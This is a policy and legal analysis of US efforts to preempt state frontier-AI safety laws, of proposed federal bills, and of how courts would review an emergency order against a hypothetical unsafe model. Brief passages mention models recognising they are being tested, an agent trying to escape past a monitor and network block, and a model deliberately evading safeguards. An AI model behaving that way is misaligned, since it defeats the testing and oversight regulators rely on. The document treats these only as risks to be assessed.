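Congress came close to blocking state laws like SB 53 before California had passed it. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium covered nearly any state rule that would restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but allowed laws that made AI easier to use. Senators tried to save it by cutting it to five years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

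Supporters of preemption tried again that November. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state systems (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill, while the White House drafted an executive order. The draft called state AI laws "cumbersome" and criticized SB 53 and a Colorado AI law, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Congress passed the defense bill in December without a preemption clause.

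Trump signed the final order on December 11, 2025. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has used this argument to fight every federal preemption attempt since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

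Without a new federal statute, the Justice Department would have a difficult case against SB 53. In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state law can therefore survive even if it changes how companies elsewhere make a product they sell nationally.

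In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law barring states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the proposal, states would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

### What the newer clauses would block

The June draft of the Great American AI Act made the same distinction. For three years, it would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." States could still have regulated what happened once a model was deployed, and their general laws would have stayed in force.

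The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The states would have stopped enforcing their own versions, but their attorneys general could have enforced the federal one. It also listed two other California laws that the draft would have blocked at least in part. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video.

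Bullock expects courts would have invalidated many more state laws, including parts of a Texas law against building AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. Some state laws on children's chatbots were also at risk, because a company might have to train its model differently to obey them.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act's July text would preempt state laws on model development only where they regulate a developer's disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside assessments of how it manages that risk, or its reports of safety incidents to government. The bill expressly preserves state laws that protect minors. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the preemption clause is aimed at laws like the three state frontier laws.

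Section 9 is narrower than the June clause but has no expiry date. It would block state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it does not define "new". California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law predates Section 9. A developer would answer that Section 9 stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and would cite the sponsors' summary.

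A small model might also fall outside section 9, which bars state audit rules only for catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks from frontier models, so a state could argue that it may still require audits of a specialized biology model trained with a hundredth of a frontier model's computing power.

The MONITOR Act would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in force, while the Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden some state laws.

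### One state testing rule under each clause

A hypothetical state law requires developers to test 300 times whether each frontier model will help with biological weapons before releasing it in the state, and to keep the results for five years. The 2025 moratorium would easily have blocked this law because the law regulates AI models.

The June draft would also have blocked state rules requiring safety tests before deployment, because its definition of development includes evaluating, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds. A state could probably still enforce a rule requiring the same tests after deployment, since that would not regulate development. By then, however, anyone might have used the model or downloaded its weights.

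The state could try rewriting its rule as a ban on selling untested models, since selling happens after development. Bullock thinks that would probably fail because of National Meat Association v. Harris (2012). In that case, a federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. A ban on selling untested models would likewise work as a command to test them during development.

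The line between development and deployment could also have prevented states from regulating a company's internal use of its models. If deployment means making a model available to outsiders, as it does in the July bill, everything before that would be development, and a state could not have set special rules for the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Under the July bill, whether a state could require a test would depend on who runs it and who sees the results. Section 9 does not plainly cover a test that a developer runs itself and keeps private. A developer would object that the bill preserves state rules on deployers only if those rules impose no duties on developers concerning evaluation or release. The state would reply that this condition limits an exception and cannot extend the ban. The state probably has the better argument, but it would struggle to enforce its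 rule because it could not require developers to report their results, hire an outside tester or get a certificate. Its attorney general might have to rely on a whistleblower or on general investigative powers.

The table shows whether the state could enforce several versions of its rule. The last column assumes that the state's rule is stronger than the federal one.

| What the state requires | 2025 moratorium | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act |
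|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests before release and keeps the results | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Developer also sends the results to the state | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outside laboratory tests before release | No | No | No | Yes |
| Developer tests after release and keeps the results | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| State agencies buy only models that passed | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |

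The last row is different because a state that buys software is acting as a customer, and courts often do not treat its choices as regulation. Under any of these clauses, a large state could use its purchasing to encourage testing, although a developer could refuse and give up the sales.

### The case for one federal rule

Frontier developers usually release the same model in every state. If Illinois required a change to a model's training, users in Florida would probably get the changed model too, even though they can't vote in Illinois. Obernolte and Trahan similarly argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines."

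The federal government also has more expertise, including weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and long experience of writing technical rules. Bullock, who opposed the June draft as written, thinks this is a major reason to want a federal law. Under SB 315, for example, developers pay their own auditors, and the act gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. The June draft would have let CAISI license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest.

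Supporters of preemption often cite the cost of complying with many different laws. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, the July bill would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations." That cost is still fairly small for frontier safety, because only three states have such laws and the laws are very similar. It could grow quickly if states began requiring different tests. Compliance costs are already a more serious problem for companies that sell hiring software or chatbots, but section 9 would leave most rules for those products to the states.

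### The case for keeping state laws

States have passed AI safety laws, but Congress has not. Bullock's main objection to the June draft was that it would block the laws states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will probably be more dangerous and voters more worried. Congress finds it much harder than state legislatures to pass such laws, so a federal compromise written for the models of 2026 could remain in place long after it was out of date. A critic made this point in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), complaining that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

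Preemption could also end state duties before the federal duties replacing them take effect. If the July FRONTIER Act became law on March 1, 2027, section 9, its preemption provision, would apply that day, but developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish and follow a federal safety framework. California could therefore lose its power to enforce existing frameworks a year before the federal duty began. Licensed audits would start even later. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption of each state duty until companies had to obey the federal version.

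The June draft had the opposite problem, because its federal duties might not have lasted. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have ended the audit program after three years unless Congress renewed it. Companies would have had up to a year to hire their first auditor, so the audits might have lasted only two years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that the transparency duties would also have expired, along with the freeze on state laws. States could then have resumed making their own rules, but would have lost three years of experience with them.

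Trahan's office argues that letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law would protect the public if federal officials did nothing. This is an advantage over the 2025 moratorium. But under the July bill, a state could not sue an auditor's client over a violation while the U.S. attorney general was already suing over it. If the state sued first, a later federal suit would put the state case on hold. The state case could resume if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding result. If federal officials agreed to a binding but very lenient settlement, the state might be unable to seek more.

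### Unreliable tests as an argument for both sides

Supporters of preemption can argue that states should not require tests nobody trusts. Suppose ten states each required a different test, and each test wrongly failed 5% of harmless models. If the errors were independent, a harmless model would pass all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A developer releasing one model nationally would have to satisfy all ten states, so a wrong result in any of them could delay the release nationwide.

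Opponents of preemption can use the same uncertainty to argue against relying on a single federal test. If that test missed 20% of dangerous models, the whole country would be exposed to the ones it missed. State tests could catch many of those models, but only if the tests failed for different reasons, and the states might well copy each other's methods or hire the same few laboratories.

State experiments can show Congress which duties are practical, but not which state has reduced the risk of catastrophe. New York will find out whether companies can report incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois will find out what auditors discover when they are paid by the companies they audit. When one state raises its speed limit, researchers can compare its accidents with a neighbor's. They cannot do the same for a frontier model, because people use it in every state and a catastrophe that began in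 Nevada could kill people in Ohio.

Uncertainty about tests also makes a federal minimum harder to apply. Suppose a federal rule required 3,000 clean trials, made up of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the invented state required 300 clean trials, each of a different scenario. The federal rule would require ten times as many trials but could provide weaker evidence of safety. If results from runs of the same scenario had the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the federal trials would provide only as much evidence as about 59 independent ones. They would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5%, against 1% for the state's 300 trials if those were independent. A judge deciding whether the state's law was "stronger" would have to choose between experts who disagreed about the correlation. Congress could avoid this by preserving any state duty that a company can obey without breaking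 federal law.

### Why the politics changed in late 2026

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a bill that overrode state laws, according to Bullock. In June, Trahan, who had long wanted more oversight of AI, accepted broad preemption in return for federal safety duties. Roll Call noted that preemption had already brought her significant criticism. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers were afraid of losing their power to regulate. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

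The Hugging Face break-in the next month strengthened the case for both federal action and state enforcement. California sued OpenAI in November, while the federal safety bills were still in Congress. After criticism of its draft bill, Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill's limits on state law. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that federal rules should be a minimum standard.

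The midterms then gave Democrats control of the next Congress. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but says a federal standard may follow. Trahan and other Democrats now have less reason to accept preemption of state laws in exchange for a hearing on their bills. They will still need Republican votes, so they may have to offer some preemption. Jung argued in June that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise, and the election has not changed that.

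A limited compromise may be possible. Bullock thought Congress could reasonably replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects, as long as it left other state laws alone. Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act comes close to this, but it might allow the cap on research computing in California's proposed SB 27 while blocking the much milder SB 53, because the cap is not a disclosure, an outside assessment or an incident report. The June draft would almost certainly have blocked both.

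## How courts would review a finding that a model is unsafe

A company that loses before a regulator can usually go to court, whichever government wrote the rules. The judge will decide whether the official had the power, evidence and reasons to act and whether the company had fair warning, but not whether the model is safe. An agency can therefore win with imperfect tests if it explains them well, and good tests don't guarantee that it will win.

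### Evidence and reasons

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act's July text would let a judge set aside a final emergency order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," or otherwise unlawful. Courts apply the same standard to most federal agencies.

The leading case is Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). Federal regulators had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to install detachable belts, so the regulators said they could no longer be sure the rule would save lives. The Supreme Court ruled against the regulators, partly because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency may act under uncertainty, but it has to explain why the uncertainty supports the choice it made.

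Judges defer more to agencies on difficult scientific predictions. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would not leak, although no permanent storage site existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and used cautious estimates elsewhere. It said a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise, at the frontiers of science. In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), about the environmental review of a Utah railway, the Court again told judges not to second-guess such predictions.

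This deference rests on expertise, so an AI regulator with few scientists could receive less of it. The July text requires the commerce secretary to consult the under secretary for AI security but does not require that official's agreement. A judge would have less reason to defer to a secretary who had overruled the department's own experts.

An agency may also have to show that a risk is large enough to regulate. In the Benzene case (1980), the Supreme Court threw out a rule that cut workers' permitted exposure to benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Four justices said the agency first had to find that the old limit posed a significant risk. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. They also said the agency did not need to be certain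 of the risk and could make cautious assumptions.

Although the Benzene decision interpreted a workplace safety law, a developer could argue that the July text's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" demands something similar. But each person's odds of dying are a poor measure of catastrophic risk. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 Americans, each American's risk is only about three in a billion a year. The government would do better to cite Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let regulators reduce the lead in gasoline on inconclusive evidence. The court reasoned that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify acting.

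### Who decides what "imminent" means

Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright v. Raimondo. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive. They still defer when Congress has left a judgment to the agency, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate."

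The July text gives nobody the power to add to its short definition of "imminent", so a judge would have to choose between the broad reading, which covers distant catastrophes, and the narrow one. An order that relied on the broad reading could fail even if nobody disputed the tests. A judge might also adopt a middle reading like the one in Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA (1972), where the D.C. Circuit said that a pesticide could be an "imminent hazard" if it was likely to do serious harm during the year or two that ordinary proceedings would take.

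The government would have a somewhat stronger case on "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. The under secretary could probably use the minimum requirements for assessments to specify how auditors should treat uncertainty. But a rule that excluded benefits altogether would contradict the bill's benefit-risk definition, and a court would strike it down.

Congress could settle what "imminent" means by letting the secretary define it by regulation within stated limits. The Supreme Court allowed a similarly broad grant of power in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) because Congress had given the agency enough guidance on how to use it.

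### An invented emergency order

A hypothetical company, Cedar, sells online access to a frontier model. Two private evaluators and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, each have the model try 20 times to take over a replica of a city's water treatment controls.

| Evaluator | Preparation | Spending per attempt | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First private firm | Standard tools | $50 | 0 of 20 |
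| Second private firm | Standard tools | $200 | 0 of 20 |
| CAISI | Custom tools and three weeks of work on instructions | $2,000 | 9 of 20 |

The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk and orders Cedar to stop offering the model to anyone. Cedar tells the court that two of the three evaluators found nothing.

That argument is weak because, if all three methods were equally good, the chance of all nine successes falling in CAISI's group would be about 1 in 88,000. The difference almost certainly comes from CAISI's stronger elicitation. In Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council (1989), a case about a dam, the Supreme Court said that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own experts. But the secretary must still include the two negative results in the record and explain in the order why those evaluators missed what CAISI found.

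The record also has to connect a result in a laboratory to a disaster.

| What the secretary has to support | Useful evidence | Cedar's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | Full logs of all 60 attempts | The replica was easier than a real plant |
| Attackers could make use of it | The cost, skill and access CAISI needed | Customers do not have that access |
| An attack could be catastrophic | Engineers' estimates of deaths and damage | Plant staff would switch to manual control |
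| The danger is imminent | Signs that someone is preparing an attack | Nothing has happened in months of sales |
| The order fits the danger | Reasons why a narrower order would fail | Identity checks would have been enough |

The outcome of the case could depend on what access CAISI had to the model. If CAISI used only Cedar's ordinary paid service, with the safeguards on, a criminal with the same skills could do what CAISI did for $2,000 an attempt. If CAISI switched off the safeguards or retrained the model, an outsider would first have to get around the safeguards or steal the weights, so the secretary would need evidence that one of these was likely.

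Cedar's best argument may be that the order is too broad. Section 8 lets the secretary restrict part of a model's use, so a judge could ask why the secretary did not simply limit the model to identified customers or block it from industrial control systems. Regulators in State Farm made the mistake of ignoring an obvious alternative.

Cedar could also win if Commerce had published a testing method that CAISI did not follow, or if the stated reason was not the real one. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the evidence showed the department had contrived its explanation. Messages showing that officials wanted to punish Cedar for criticizing the president would similarly weaken the government's case.

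A court would judge the secretary's final order on the reasons given when it was issued, a rule the Supreme Court applied in 2020 when it stopped the government from ending a program for immigrants brought to the country as children. If the secretary issued the order on April 15 and the model succeeded 15 times out of 20 in a new CAISI test on May 20, the result would come too late to help defend the April order, though it could support renewing the order in July.

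### What happens if the order fails

Judges often send a badly explained decision back to the agency, which then makes the same decision with better reasons. The wording of section 8 could prevent this because the provisional order ends when the final one begins. If a judge set aside Cedar's final order in June, the secretary would have to start again with a new provisional order based on materially different facts. The May test might count as such facts, but a better explanation of the old tests would not.

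A judge who found the secretary's explanation inadequate could leave the order in force while the secretary corrected the explanation. Congress could also add a sentence to the bill letting the secretary reissue an order that a court had rejected only for poor reasoning.

Slow court review would be a problem for both sides. Section 8 sends challenges to the federal trial court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit. The trial court would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing, but filing the case would not suspend the order. When Anthropic challenged a Pentagon decision this year, the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule, even on an expedited schedule. A final order under section 8 lasts 90 days, so it could expire, or come up for renewal twice, before the appeal ended. Courts can still rule on an expired order if the same dispute is likely to recur and always ends too quickly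 for review.

Cedar might also argue that losing its main product for 45 days without seeing a judge violates due process. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), which upheld a law letting inspectors shut down dangerous mines before any hearing. But mine owners could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, whereas Cedar might wait 40 days for the decision from its hearing.

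The July text allows an early constitutional challenge to section 8 itself or to the secretary's authority. It does not clearly allow an early claim that the secretary misused a valid law to punish a company for its opinions, so Cedar might have to wait for a final order to make that claim. A judge might well hear it sooner, though, because the Supreme Court said in Webster v. Doe (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court.

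### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic made a claim of that kind in its case against the Pentagon. Its contracts barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses," and it refused. In early March, he excluded Claude from the military's supply chain under a 2018 law on risky information technology.

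On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. None of this evidence required a test of how dangerous Claude is, because the department's concern was that the model might refuse to do what the military wanted.

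The majority thought judges owed the department "more deference" on assessments of national security, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. But the court interpreted the law itself. It concluded that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the law as aimed at people who deliberately subvert systems by deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

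The retaliation claim failed because the department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. The court accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, according to the opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But the company had campaigned for limits on AI for years without punishment, and the department had given it a share of a $200 million contract in July 2025. A month before this ruling, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security."

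A commerce secretary defending an emergency order would cite the D.C. Circuit's decision and the court's refusal in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Cedar could face the same comparison if it asked a judge to suspend the order against it.

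But the Pentagon was deciding what to use in its own systems, whereas an emergency order would stop a company from selling to anyone. A commentary in Just Security argues that courts should defer heavily to decisions about the government's own systems and much less to actions that cut a company off from other customers. The law behind the exclusion also required the secretary to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Section 8 has no such requirement, so Cedar would have to rely on State Farm to argue that less intrusive measures were available.

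The government does not always win security cases. In August, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit partly reversed a ruling against the drone maker DJI, which was challenging its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies (Garcia, 2026). The Anthropic decision may also be overturned. On October 13, the company asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

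### Fines and fair notice

Courts examine a law's wording more closely when the government wants to punish someone. In General Electric v. EPA (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading of its rule on toxic chemicals but canceled a $25,000 fine because the company could not have known about that reading.

A law that imposes fines for taking too much risk could also be unconstitutionally vague. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with past convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its risk and decide how much was too much, and they could not do this consistently. The Court added that laws can normally use words like "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what a person did on a particular occasion.

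The FRONTIER Act's benchmark has some of the same weaknesses, since competent auditors could disagree about both the benefits and the risk. The July text mostly avoids a vagueness challenge because it sets no fine for missing the benchmark. If Congress added one, developers would have a good argument that nobody could tell in advance what was illegal, although courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. An emergency order, such as one requiring Cedar to switch off its model by noon on Friday, would give much better notice because it has to describe the restrictions and set a timetable for compliance.

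Courts could also reject a fine because of how it was imposed. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house judge to fine an investment manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud, and the Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring the attorney general to sue for fines in federal court. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't specify who would impose its fine of at least $1 million a day, and a developer would cite Jarkesy if the Energy Department tried to impose it without going to court.

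In a case under section 8, the jury would decide only whether Cedar had disobeyed the order, because the bill does not let a company challenge the validity of a final order at that stage. That is probably fair if a judge has already had a chance to review the order, but judges ordinarily cannot review provisional orders. In United States v. Mendoza-Lopez (1987), the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors base a crime on a deportation order that the defendants had no real chance to challenge in court. An executive facing 10 years in prison for breaking a provisional order would make the same argument.

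### Making companies describe their risks

Almost every bill would require developers to publish something, and the First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. The most lenient standard for these requirements comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to state in his advertising that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Under that standard, the government can usually require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product or service if the rule serves a reasonable purpose and is not too burdensome.

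Required statements about disputed risks are harder to defend. California required a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate after an international agency classed it as a probable cause of cancer, though American regulators and others disagreed. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not force companies to carry the warning. The next year, in NetChoice v. Bonta, the same court blocked a California law that required websites to report on how their services might expose children to harmful material, objecting that it forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject.

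In the invented case, the government could probably require Cedar to publish that 9 of CAISI's 20 attempts succeeded, along with the test conditions. A rule making Cedar declare its own model a threat to the nation's water supply would be much harder to defend in court. The July text mostly requires the first kind of disclosure. Its transparency reports cover facts such as a model's release date, languages and test results, and companies can redact trade secrets and security details.

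The rule on auditors' reports is more open to a free-speech challenge. The largest developers would have to publish an auditor's findings on their own websites, including any judgment that their safeguards are inadequate. A developer that disagreed could claim that the government was making it spread someone else's opinion. Congress could avoid this by having the under secretary publish the redacted reports instead, since the auditor already sends them to the government.

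### Lessons from drugs and nuclear power

Other agencies regulate dangerous products without fully measuring how safe they are. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug after tests on a few thousand people. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. If 10 million people took the drug, 10,000 could have that side effect. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval.

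Drug law requires an applicant to submit "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable," not proof that a drug can never hurt anyone. Congress could use the same phrase for AI. A court could then ask whether a developer had used the best available methods, and developers would have to adopt better ones as evaluators invented them. An agency would still need to name those methods, or developers and officials would argue about which ones were reasonable.

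Drugs also go through trials in stages, much like the conditional approval suggested earlier for AI models, and a drug's effects in a trial predict its effects on later patients fairly well. Tests of an AI model are a weaker guide to later harm, because the model may recognize that it is being tested and users may try to turn it into a weapon. Drug injuries also usually happen to one person at a time, so regulators can spot a pattern and withdraw the drug, whereas a catastrophic ability in an AI model might not become clear until it causes a catastrophe.

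Nuclear regulators estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a power cut, and follow each through the failures needed to damage the reactor core:

yearly chance of core damage ≈ sum over starting events of (yearly frequency × chance that every protection fails)

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, an outage leads to core damage about once in 200,000 years. Now suppose that 1 outage in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both generators. The estimate rises to about once in 18,000 years, and the flood accounts for most of the danger. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators at once.

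AI developers could draw the same kind of diagram for a case in which an agent tries to escape, a monitor misses the attempt and a network block fails. The diagram would show which safeguards could fail together, and inspectors could check whether a company had prepared for each path. But as with aviation's risk limits, the final probability would mean little without measured failure rates, and a model might also get past a safeguard on purpose.

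The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors before it had reliable probabilities. It required several layers of protection and used risk estimates mainly to find weak points. Even then it sometimes trusted the estimates too much. In January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary of its first major risk study, after reviewers found that the study understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

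The Atomic Energy Act gave the commission room to work this way because it requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which the D.C. Circuit said in Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC (1987) does not mean zero risk. A similar phrase in an AI law would leave more of the judgment to the regulator, and courts would still have to respect that delegation under Loper Bright. The FRONTIER Act instead requires mitigation adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risks, which gives both sides reason to argue in court over quantities that nobody can yet measure.
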